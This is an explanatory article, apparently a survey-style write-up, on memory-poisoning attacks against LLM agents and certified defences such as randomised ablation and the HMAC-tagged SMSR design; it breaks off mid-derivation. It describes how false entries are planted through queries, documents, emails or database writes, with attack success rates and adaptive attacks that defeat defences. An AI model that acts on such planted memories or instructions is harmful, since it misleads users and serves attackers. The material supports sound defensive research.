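# Certified robustness for language model agents with persistent memory against malicious outputs

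## How stored memory can be poisoned, and what a certificate promises

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as web search, email or a company database. The model retains nothing between conversations, so many developers add a persistent memory, a store of text records that the agent writes in one session and can retrieve in later ones. Users then don't have to repeat themselves, and the agent can reuse methods that worked before. But an attacker who gets a few false or malicious entries into the store can influence the agent's answers and actions weeks later, in conversations the attacker never sees. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

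Certified robustness is one response to memory poisoning. Most defences try to recognise bad entries or answers, and their designers report how often known attacks got through. A certified defence comes with a proof that, as long as the attacker stays within a stated budget, the chance of a bad result cannot exceed a stated figure, whatever text the attacker writes. The value of this proof depends on how the memory works, who can write to it and exactly which bad result the proof covers.

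### From a conversation to a stored entry and back

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish three kinds of long-term memory: facts about the user or the surroundings, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can follow again. They also find four ways that agents create entries. Text may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may ask the agent to save whatever seems relevant. The agent may save a summary of a long conversation when its context window fills up or the session ends. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The model decides what to keep unless someone dictates the exact words.

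Agents usually retrieve memory entries by similarity of meaning. In the design that *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) takes as standard, each entry consists of a text and its embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the agent computes its embedding and compares it with the stored ones by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two embeddings, treated as vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The agent then adds the text of a fixed number of the most similar entries to the model's context, the material the model reads before it answers.

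*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) also tested two alternative designs, one in which a second language model picks the relevant entries and one in which the assistant loads every stored memory into the context, as ChatGPT does.

Suppose a company's agent answers questions about internal policy and keeps one memory for all staff. Employees may spend up to $5,000 without the finance chief's approval. In March, somebody falsely tells the agent that the limit has gone up to $50,000. After the conversation, the agent saves a one-line summary of the supposed change, together with its embedding. In May, a colleague asks how large an order she can place without approval. Her question is equally close in meaning to the false entry and the genuine policy record, so the agent retrieves both. The false figure looks like an update of the true one, and the model answers $50,000.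 This happens without any change to the model or the program code, and the person who planted the figure need not have logged in since March.

The attack could have failed if the agent had not saved the remark, if other entries had crowded it out of the search results, or if the model had relied on the older record. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore measure separately whether the agent writes the false entry, whether it later retrieves the entry, and whether the entry then changes what the agent does. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked trials in which the agent gives the output the attacker wanted. Papers differ in the stage at which they start counting, so a rate that assumes successful retrieval will look higher than one that covers all three stages.

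### Who can write to the memory

The most direct way to poison memory is to write to the database. Sharma considers an attacker who can add records because of a misconfigured store, a stolen backup with write permission, or SQL injection (inserting database commands through an input field). These records never pass through the agent, so they lack any mark that the legitimate path leaves on what it stores. A defence can therefore look for records without such a mark.

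Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user without such access can poison an agent's memory just by asking it questions, because the agent saves its own replies and later consults them as examples. This harms other people only if they use the same memory. Dong and colleagues say that shared memory is common in existing agents, and that an attacker could still hijack an account if each user has a separate memory.

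The remaining route is outside content, which also reaches private memories. Agents read web pages, documents, emails and the output of other software as they work, and text from any of these may end up in memory. The attackers whom Dash and colleagues study have no account with the agent and cannot see its memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) examines an assistant that reads a user's mail and saves something from each message, so an attacker could get text into its memory by sending an email.

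When a poisoned entry comes from a user or a document, the agent writes it to memory the same way it writes genuine entries, so little distinguishes them afterwards. A language model reads its context as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell where each part came from, and summarizing blends the parts further. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current agents for tracking the source of a stored entry. When the agent later retrieves a sentence that came from a stranger's web page, that sentence has the same standing as something the user said.

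### What attacks have achieved

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, shaped much of the later work. They tested it on GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record in memory succeeded, and 76.8% of later test questions produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. The second rate varied widely, from 57% on one set of hospital records to 99% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

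Those agents started with an empty memory or with four genuine records, though ordinary queries arrived alongside the attack. A store that has been in use for a year would hold far more. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine entries. The success rate fell from 62% to about 6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model. When the agent retrieved ten entries per question instead of three, the rates rose again, to 38% and 27%. Genuine entries thus take places in the context that false ones would otherwise fill, and retrieving more entries lets more of the false ones back in. The experiment was narrow, because it used a single pair of patients and matched questions to memories by counting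 the letters that differ between them, whereas most agents compare meanings. Dong and colleagues had earlier raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100. Success dropped from 69% to 31% on one set of hospital records, but stayed above 80% on another and on the shopping task.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Pulipaka and colleagues tested what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which instructions hidden in a document make an assistant store an invented fact about its user that lies dormant until a relevant conversation comes up. When the aim was to change the assistant's opinions or manner, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64%. When the aim was to change what the assistant does with its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude only 6.5%. But once a false memory was back in the context, every model tested, including Claude, acted on it in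 60% to 89% of related agent tasks, compared with 17% or less of unrelated tasks. Torres and colleagues report a similar pattern for their email attack, with about 98% of the planted messages stored and about 60% later activated.

The success of an attack also depends on the design of the memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) compared five memory systems by placing a malicious text in a single tool result and then giving the agent a sequence of ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model, the text influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the sequences, depending on the memory system. After a second model had tuned the text to each system, the range was 30% to 71%. Filling the memory beforehand with about fifty earlier conversations weakened the attack considerably, but no particular amount of dilution can be relied on. No system then showed the attacker's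 behaviour in more than about 5% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences with Memora, one of the five systems, still contained at least one such task.

All of these figures come from researchers' own experiments. O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, published in the trade publication ITPro in November 2026, likewise presents memory poisoning as a technique that researchers are now warning about. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* covers researchers' demonstration of an attack on the memory of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using a flaw that they disclosed and that has since been fixed. Some evidence suggests that memory poisoning is also used outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite a Microsoft security report of February 2026 on the manipulation of assistants' memory for profit. Help Net Security's *AI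 coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a related case, in which a security firm found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer that was meant to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install malicious software. Such a file is not a memory store, but it is also lasting text that an agent trusts.

### Why a low success rate is not a guarantee

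A defence that stops every known attack it is tested against may still fail when an attacker who knows of it tries a new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

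A defence for memory has also weakened when the attack was adapted to it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a rule against saving memories from outside documents, using an automatic search to find the best wording. On Kimi-K2.6, the rule held the share of successful injections to 6.2%. When they reran their search for an attack with access to the defended prompt, the share rose to 64.6%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the same defence blocked every injection in both rounds, but that result covers only two attacks.

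An operator wants to know the success rate of the best possible attack. Any attack tested in an experiment succeeds at most that often, apart from chance variation between trials, so experiments can provide a lower bound on the worst case but not an upper bound. Larger samples only measure the same attack more precisely. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call judging robustness by a test attack a common pitfall. An upper bound requires an argument about how the defence works that covers every text an attacker could write.

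### The four parts of a certificate

In the invented example, the company's certificate might state that if the attacker gets at most one malicious entry into the memory, the probability that the agent gives the attacker's spending limit is at most 10%, provided that certain conditions hold. The statement is meaningful only if it includes the limit on malicious entries, the malicious output, the probability bound and the conditions.

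The attack budget, t, is the largest number of malicious entries that the certificate covers. The attacker can word these entries in any way. Xiang and colleagues, who protect answers drawn from retrieved documents, also assume that the attacker knows the defence, the model and the user's question, and can choose where the malicious passages rank in the search results. If the number of malicious entries exceeds t, the certificate guarantees nothing. Budgets in this field are small, often one to three entries, whereas Dong and colleagues submitted ten or fifteen attack queries for each target. A certificate for t = 1 would not cover an attack on that scale unless something else kept all but one of the resulting entries out of the store.

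Sharma defines the outcome that the certificate excludes as a response containing a false claim that the attacker chose in advance, such as the $50,000 limit. The bound does not cover responses in which the agent gives some other wrong figure or says that it does not know.

The probability needs a statement of what is random. In Sharma's definition a system is secure at the level (t, δ) if, for any attacker who injects at most t entries,

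Pr[the response is malicious] ≤ δ.

Here δ applies to one answer to one question, and the chance comes from the defence's own random choices. If a hundred employees ask a question, a δ of 10% allows up to ten wrong answers on average. Xiang and colleagues use a procedure without randomness. For each question in a test set, they determine whether a correct answer survives every attack within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which it does. A certified accuracy of 80% would mean that four questions in five are safe from those attacks and the fifth has no guarantee, not that each question has an 80% chance of a correct answer. The figure applies only to that test set and could be higher or lower on new questions.

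A certificate also depends on assumptions. Its proof may require that a cryptographic key stays secret, that the defence draws its samples truly at random, or that a second model judges the answers correctly. If one of these conditions fails in practice, the certified percentage no longer applies, even if the mathematics is flawless, and there is usually no visible sign of the failure. The budget and the assumptions therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the percentage.

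### Limiting malicious outputs and guaranteeing correct ones

A certificate in this field can guarantee either an upper limit on malicious outputs, as in Sharma's definition, or a lower limit on correct outputs, and the percentages for the two are easy to confuse. Xiang and colleagues prove limits of the second kind. They show that the quality score of the answer will not fall below a value τ, whatever the attacker inserts within the budget. For a question with a single right answer, the score is 1 or 0, so τ = 1 means the answer stays correct.

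The difference matters because an answer can be neither malicious nor correct. If no answer can be both, a guarantee that the answer is correct with probability at least 90% implies that it is malicious with probability at most 10%. But a limit on the probability of a malicious answer does not guarantee any correct answers. An agent that refuses every question meets even a limit of zero, no matter how many entries are poisoned, and never gives a correct answer.

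In tests by Sunil and colleagues, one version of their filter, which scored each candidate memory for trustworthiness, rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, including genuine ones, so nothing entered the memory. A limit on malicious outputs therefore has to be read together with a measure of usefulness. Sharma measures usefulness by counting correct answers to questions when nobody is attacking, but this result is experimental and not part of the proof. It also does not show how often the agent answers correctly during an attack. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from giving useful answers could succeed without violating the certificate.

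How much harm a refusal does depends on the question. If an employee asks whether she may approve a large payment, a refusal sends her to the finance department and does little harm. If she asks whom to call in an emergency, the lack of an answer may itself be harmful.

A lower limit on correct outputs is more useful but harder to obtain. Xiang and colleagues point out that it makes sense only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a careful human reader could not tell from the passages alone what is true. If the company's memory holds one genuine record of the spending limit and two false ones, no method that relies on the memory alone can guarantee the correct answer, $5,000. A method that declines to answer can still keep the agent from saying $50,000.

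## Randomised smoothing and ablation for classifiers

The proofs that protect agent memories developed from proofs about classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Nobody can check how a large network would respond to every possible change, so randomised smoothing runs the network on many random variations of the input and returns the most common label. The proof uses the probabilities of these variations, which are easy to calculate, and doesn't require knowing how the network works inside.

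### Gaussian noise and the certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem on which much of the later work builds. Their method adds Gaussian noise, random amounts that follow the bell curve, to every pixel of an image. Suppose the network gives a noisy copy the label A with probability pA, and gives it any other label with probability at most pB. The smoothed classifier then returns A, and it will still return A after an attacker alters the image, as long as the size of the alteration stays below

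R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28. The radius R therefore grows with σ and with the lead of the winning label.

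Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one pixel by almost 0.64, or a hundred pixels by almost 0.064 each, without changing the label.

The reason is that an alteration only shifts the centre of a wide cloud of noisy images. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the network must return each label with similar probability on both. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network's probability of returning A would fall most for a given shift. With two labels, even that network returns A on the altered image with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − size/σ). In the example, an alteration of size 0.5 lowers the probability of A from 90% to 61% at worst, and one of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where A is no longer the more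 likely label. They also proved that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the network than pA and pB.

Noise also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly without an attack, and 49% were provably labelled correctly under any attack up to a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best noise level was σ = 1, which lowered accuracy without an attack to 44% and provable accuracy to 12%.

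### Keeping a few random parts

A limit on the total size of an alteration is a good model of an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, but not of one who changes a few pixels completely. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) addresses the second case by removing parts of the input instead of adding noise to all of it. Its classifier keeps k of the d pixels at random, blanks out the rest and labels what remains. It repeats this with new random choices and returns the most common label.

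The proof needs only the chance that a sample misses everything the attacker has changed. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k parts out of d. If the attacker controls t parts, C(d − t, k) of these choices avoid all of them. Every choice is equally likely, so

Pr[the sample misses all t parts] = C(d − t, k) / C(d, k).

A sample is contaminated if it contains at least one of the attacker's parts. The probability of this is Δ = 1 − C(d − t, k) / C(d, k), the hypergeometric formula for drawing without replacement. For a single altered part, it reduces to k/d.

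The guarantee follows from comparing the original input with the altered one, using the same random choice of parts for both. When the choice misses the altered parts, the classifier receives the same material and behaves the same way. The attacker can affect the label only when the choice includes an altered part, which happens with probability Δ. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most Δ. At worst, the leading label loses Δ and the runner-up gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. A label that leads by more than 2Δ still wins, whatever the attacker puts into the t parts.

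A hypothetical spam filter reads random samples of 3 sentences from a 20-sentence email, in which an attacker may rewrite any 2 sentences. The chance that a sample contains no rewritten sentence is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18, or 71.6%, so Δ, the chance that it contains at least one, is 28.4%. If the filter labels 80% of samples "spam" and 20% "not spam", the lead of 60 percentage points exceeds 2Δ, which is 56.8 points, so the label is safe. In the worst case, "spam" still has 51.6% of samples. The proof would fail if the attacker could rewrite 3 sentences, because 2Δ would be 80.7 points. It would also fail against 2 rewritten sentences if each sample had 5 sentences, because 2Δ would be 89.5 points.

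Smaller samples thus make contamination less likely, but they also give the classifier less information. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, did the same for text with RanMASK, a method that hides random words. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the median number of altered pixels or words that the certificate allows for, counting misclassified inputs as having no protection.

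| Task | Share of input kept | Clean accuracy | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5 of 784 pixels | 32.3% | none |
| | 45 of 784 pixels | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| | 100 of 784 pixels | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 60% of words | 96.2% | 1 word |
| | 10% of words | 91.1% | 5 words |
| | 5% of words | 85.8% | 5 words |
| Sentiment (SST2) | 80% of words | 92.4% | 1 word |
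| | 20% of words | 81.4% | 2 words |
| | 10% of words | 49.6% | none |

Hiding words works well only when the input indicates the answer in several places. A classifier can still identify a news report's topic with nine in ten words hidden, because many words in the report point to the same topic. Sentiment, however, often depends on one word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". If the method hides that word in more than half of the samples, most votes come from samples with no evidence of the sentiment.

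### Certificates for text

RanMASK differs from the image method in a way that weakens its guarantee. Zeng and colleagues observe that the leading label can lose votes only on contaminated samples that had that label before the attack, so they multiply Δ by β, the share of contaminated samples that had it. This is correct if β is calculated for the words the attacker changes. But they estimate β by averaging over random positions, and in their experiments they set it equal to the label's overall probability. An attacker would choose words like "love", whose presence makes the label more likely than average, so the true β would be higher.

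The choice of β can decide whether a text gets a certificate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the method keeps 4 words of 40, the attacker changes 5, and the leading label has a probability of 90%. Δ is then 42.7%. With β = 0.9, the label keeps at least 51.6% and the text gets a certificate. With β = 1, the only value that is safe against every attacker, the lower limit is 47.3% and the text does not get one. The word counts for RanMASK in the table are therefore estimates of robustness, not strict proofs.

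RanMASK's certificate covers only word replacements, so inserting a single word voids it (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *CERT-ED*, also covers insertions and deletions by deleting each word independently with a fixed probability p and closing the gaps. The rule is essentially the same, requiring a lead of more than twice the chance of contamination, but this chance is now 1 − pʳ for r edits. With p = 0.9 and a lead of 90 points, the certificate covers five edits. On satirical and genuine news stories of about 385 words, the median certificate covered eight edits, and clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.1%. On film reviews, the median was two edits, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%.

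The guarantee also applies when the classifier sees only the altered text. For example, a spam filter receives an email only after an attacker has edited it. The number of edits between the original and the altered version is the same in both directions, so if the label of the received text has a large enough lead, the original would have had the same label.

*RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to the models that rank documents in search results. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use large language models as the classifiers and replace words with synonyms, arguing that masking breaks a text's grammar and meaning. They count only the votes from the largest group of variants with similar meanings. Their proof that this grouping strengthens the certificate assumes that it raises the probability of the leading label and lowers that of every other label. The stronger certificate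 is unjustified for any text where this assumption fails.

### Estimating the probabilities

All of these theorems use the exact probability of each label, which nobody can compute for a large model. Even 20 sentences taken 3 at a time give 1,140 possible samples, and longer inputs give far more. In practice, the defender runs the model on a limited number of random samples and calculates a lower bound on the leading label's true probability, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method. This method finds the smallest probability that is still reasonably compatible with the observed votes.

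The defender chooses an acceptable error rate α for the lower bound. If α is 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that unlucky sampling puts the bound above the true probability, which could lead to a false certificate. The confidence level is 1 − α, or 95%. If all n runs agree, the lower bound is α to the power 1/n. At 95% confidence, five unanimous runs give a lower bound of only 55%, while a hundred give 97%. The spam filter needs a bound above 78.4% to withstand two rewritten sentences, so certifying a label takes at least 13 runs, even if they all agree.

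Image classifiers take little enough compute to run thousands of times. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and a fresh set of 100,000 to bound its probability, with α = 0.1%. They needed separate sets because a bound calculated from the same votes that picked the winner would be too optimistic. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 and 5,000 samples for these two steps, with α = 5%. For a language model agent, every sample requires a separate model call, so these sample sizes are impractical for ordinary use.

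The chance of issuing a false certificate also grows with the number of certificates. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams of learning agents in which every agent needs a certificate at every step. Four agents acting over 25 steps need 100 certificates, so even with α = 0.1% for each, the chance that at least one is false could approach 10%. The simplest remedy is to divide α by the number of certificates, but each certificate then requires stronger evidence.

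### The ideal classifier and a single vote

Even a correct certificate of this kind does not guarantee the answer a user receives. Levine and Feizi note that their bound applies to the true smoothed classifier, which would result from infinitely many samples, and not necessarily to an estimate of it. A real system takes one vote over a limited number of runs, and the result can differ from the true smoothed classifier's answer.

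In the spam filter example, the certificate is correct for the ideal classifier, but a filter that votes over a finite number of samples can still let the email through. After the worst attack that the bound allows, "spam" keeps 51.6% of the probability, so the ideal classifier still returns "spam". A majority vote over five samples would return "not spam" 47% of the time, and a vote over 1,001 samples would do so about 16% of the time.

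Cohen and colleagues handle this by letting the classifier abstain when the vote is close, so that it returns a label different from the ideal one with probability at most α. The attacker can also exploit this by making an alteration within the certified radius that pushes the probabilities towards a tie, so that the classifier abstains most of the time. Without an attack, the ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000.

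A guarantee for a single vote must instead bound the chance that enough of its runs contain the attacker's material to decide the result. In the spam example, each run has a 28.4% chance of contamination, so the chance that at least three of five independent runs are contaminated is 14%. This calculation works for any number of runs and requires no estimate of the label probabilities. But it bounds the attacker's success only if clean samples never produce the label the attacker wants, and the filter in the example mislabels 20% of samples even without an attack.

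### Why removal suits stored text

Gaussian noise suits pixel values, which can change by small amounts, but it has no natural meaning for written records such as a policy containing the figure "$5,000". A system could add noise to a text's numerical embedding, but the certificate would then cover only attacks that move the embedding a short distance. The attack budget for a memory limits the number of malicious entries, not their wording, and randomised ablation can certify robustness under this kind of limit.

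Removing pixels also leaves the remaining evidence intact. Levine and Feizi compared their removal method with one by Lee and colleagues that replaces most pixels with random values, so the classifier cannot tell which pixels are genuine. Removal certified robustness to 8 altered pixels for a typical digit and 16 for a typical ImageNet photograph, compared with 4 and 1 for random replacement. Using a simplified model of ImageNet-sized images, they calculated that a sample with pixels removed carries more than twice as much information about the original as a randomised one, even though it keeps slightly fewer genuine pixels.

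Memory entries also have an advantage over words and pixels because a list with some records missing is still a normal list, which a language model can read without special training. A sentence without its verb may be unreadable. Levine and Feizi, and Zeng and colleagues, had to train their classifiers on incomplete inputs. However, the weakness that appeared with sentiment remains. If only one of 20 retrieved entries contains the answer and each run reads 3 entries, 85% of the runs will not include it.

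### Smoothing numbers that agents exchange

Gaussian noise can still be useful where agents exchange numbers. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, simulated ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents arranged in a ring. Each agent held a number between 0 and 1, received its neighbours' numbers and tried to agree with them, while malicious agents reported false values. With the defence, an agent queried each neighbour several times with slightly different inputs, discarded the extreme replies and averaged the rest. It then smoothed its own decision in the same way. Honest agents ended up an average of 0.013 away from where they would have been without an attack, compared with 0.125 when undefended.

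The theorem behind this defence divides the possible decisions into regions and applies the radius of Cohen and colleagues to the most likely region. The simulated agents instead return a trimmed average, which the theorem does not cover, so the good results are experimental and not certified. The defence also assumes that false reports stay within a fixed distance of the true value and that repeated queries will expose inconsistent ones. A false memory entry satisfies neither assumption, because it can be as far from the truth as the attacker wants and is the same every time the agent retrieves it.

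### What changes when the output is free text

Every proof so far counts votes for labels. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, examine voting when a language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their attacker poisons the training data rather than a memory, but voting raises the same difficulties. They split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. One poisoned example can corrupt only one model, so it can change only one vote. If the winner leads by at least 2t + 1 votes, t poisoned examples cannot change the result. Defences that answer from separate groups of retrieved passages use similar reasoning.

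Free text causes two problems for such a vote. First, each token depends on those before it, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if the attacker can change the third. Second, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ different replies of a hundred tokens. If the models vote on whole replies, many will produce slightly different versions of the same answer, and no version may get enough votes for a useful lead.

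A guarantee that no token changes is often stricter than needed, since harmless rewording would violate it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, where the text stays exactly the same, from validity, where the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful text. Validity limits malicious outputs in the way that Sharma's definition does for memory.

Suppose that 20 models vote on the next word after "mix the bleach with". "Water" gets 10 votes, "cold" 7, "ammonia" 2 and "warm" 1. Two poisoned examples can make "cold" win by moving two votes from "water", which changes the wording but harms nobody. The attacker needs five poisoned examples to make "ammonia" win, because it must take votes from both leading words. Ghitu and Wicker use this calculation, shown here with invented numbers, to certify validity.

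Their strongest result is for tool selection, where the output is effectively a label. They trained 500 small models to choose among 150 software tools. For the typical request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

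The guarantees were much weaker for longer text. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between replies, the best voting method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens on average would stay unchanged against one poisoned example, and only about one token against nine. Certificates against a specified harmful reply covered 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and 8 or 9 tokens against nine. But each certificate applies only to that exact sequence of tokens, so it does not rule out the same dangerous advice in other words.

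An agent that answers from memory faces the same problem, since "up to $50,000" and "anything below fifty thousand dollars" are the same false answer in different words. A second model can restore a short list of labels by classifying what each answer claims, and those labels can then be counted. The counting argument works again, but only if the second model labels the answers correctly.

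## How SMSR signs memories, samples them and bounds malicious answers

Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval (SMSR), which Sharma introduced in June 2026, is the only published system that applies randomised ablation to the memory of a working agent. It uses tags and voting to protect against different attackers. SMSR attaches a cryptographic tag to each record the agent stores, and later ignores any record whose tag is missing or wrong. It then answers each question several times from different random samples of the tagged records, and a second model labels the answers so that SMSR can count them as votes.

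### The database attacker and the authenticated user

The database attacker can write any number of records directly into the store but does not have the key that produces the tags. Sharma considers this realistic where a separate service, such as a hardware module that guards the key, does the signing.

The authenticated user talks to the agent through an ordinary account. The agent stores and tags the resulting records as usual, so this attacker doesn't need the key. In the invented company, this is the person who told the agent in March that the spending limit had gone up to $50,000. Sharma assumes that such a user can get at most t malicious entries into the memory.

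Whether that assumption holds depends on how the company runs its agent. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can submit, rejecting entries that nearly duplicate existing ones, and keeping a log that staff can use to find and remove bad entries. The proof does not cover these measures. A daily limit, for example, slows an attacker but does not stop one who adds a single entry every day for a month.

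The vote tolerates only a few malicious entries, but a database attacker could add any number, so SMSR has to remove these first. It cannot identify them by their content, because a false policy update may look exactly like a genuine one. Sharma proves that no retrieval filter that lacks evidence of where entries came from can certify robustness against an attacker who adapts to it.

### What the tag proves

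SMSR makes its tags with HMAC-SHA256. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into 256 bits that look random and change completely if one character of the text changes. Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone says nothing about who wrote the text. HMAC, short for keyed-hash message authentication code, mixes in a secret key. For a key K and a record M, the tag is

T = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M)).

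H is the hash function, K₀ is the key brought to a fixed length, and ipad and opad are two fixed bit patterns. The sign ⊕ means exclusive or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and ‖ joins two strings. The formula hashes the record with the key, then hashes the result with the key again.

The second, outer hash prevents an attacker from using one text's tag to work out a valid tag for a longer text, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) explain in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With SHA-256, someone who knows the hash of a text can calculate the hash of certain longer texts that begin with it, even without seeing the whole original. If SMSR hashed only once, a database attacker might add a sentence to a genuine record and calculate a valid tag for the longer version.

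When SMSR retrieves a record, it recomputes the tag from the text and the key and compares it with the stored one. A random guess at a 256-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, but an attacker may have better methods than guessing. Sönmez Turan and Brandão put the strength of HMAC-SHA256 against forgery at 128 bits, or roughly 2¹²⁸ computations. This is far more than any attacker can perform, so the practical danger is that the key leaks.

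Sharma calls the tag a signature, but HMAC, unlike a public-key signature scheme, uses the same key to make a tag and to check it. The component that checks memories at retrieval must therefore hold the key or ask a service that does, and an attacker who takes over that component can also produce valid tags. With public-key signatures, the component would need only the public key, which can't be used to forge signatures.

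Sharma recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module or a similar vault and replacing it every 30 to 90 days. Replacing the key invalidates all earlier memories. An operator who didn't re-tag them would start with an empty store, and SMSR's certificate is weak when there are few genuine records to sample from.

A valid tag shows that a holder of the key processed this exact text, but not that the text is true or that the person who supplied it was honest. The agent tags whatever it saves, including a lie from a colleague or a sentence from a stranger's email. Tags on individual records also cannot reveal that someone has deleted a record. If one agent writes to another's memory, the receiving system must require a tag from the sending agent, an extension that Sharma leaves for future work.

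A tag also remains valid after the company withdraws a policy. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then asked ordinary questions. Two of the systems returned both records and ranked the withdrawn policy above the current one in every scenario. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Shen and colleagues observe that SMSR's tag would not have helped, because the withdrawn policy did come from the company. If the spending limit had once been $50,000, the old record would still pass the check.

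### From a question to an answer

The tag check leaves the entries that the agent itself stored, which may include a few malicious ones from an authenticated user. SMSR then handles a question as follows.

1. It collects the m tagged entries closest in meaning to the question. This is the candidate pool, for which Sharma uses m = 20.
2. It draws k of these entries at random, with k = 5 in Sharma's design. Every set of five is equally likely.
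3. The agent answers the question with only those five entries in its context.
4. A second language model, the judge, labels the answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither".
5. SMSR repeats the sampling, answering and judging until it has five labelled answers, and returns one of those with the most frequent label.

Each of Sharma's test scenarios has a true answer and a false answer that the attacker wants. A reply is labelled "correct" if it gives the true answer, "malicious" if it gives the attacker's answer, and "neither" if it does anything else, such as saying "I don't know".

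Suppose the colleague who wants to place an order in May asks about her spending limit. The pool contains the genuine record of the $5,000 limit, the false record, and 18 entries on related matters such as travel costs. One run draws the false record and answers $50,000. Another draws the genuine record and answers $5,000. The other three draw neither record, and the model answers that it cannot find the limit. The most frequent label is "neither", so the agent doesn't give the colleague the false figure, but it doesn't tell her the real limit either.

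This outcome is typical for such a pool. A single genuine record has a 25% chance of appearing in a run, the same as a single false one, so the correct answer is unlikely to win unless several records support it or the model already knows it. Random sampling weakens any claim that rests on one record, true or false, which protects users from an isolated false record but also lowers clean accuracy.

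The malicious record stays in the store after the vote, so the next person to ask about the limit faces the same false record and depends on a new set of random draws. *MemSentry* (2026) proposes assessing memories before the agent saves them, and contrasts this with SMSR, which deals with authenticated entries at retrieval.

### Deriving the certificate

The probability p that a run is contaminated, meaning that it draws at least one malicious entry, comes from the ablation formula of Levine and Feizi. If t' malicious entries have reached the pool,

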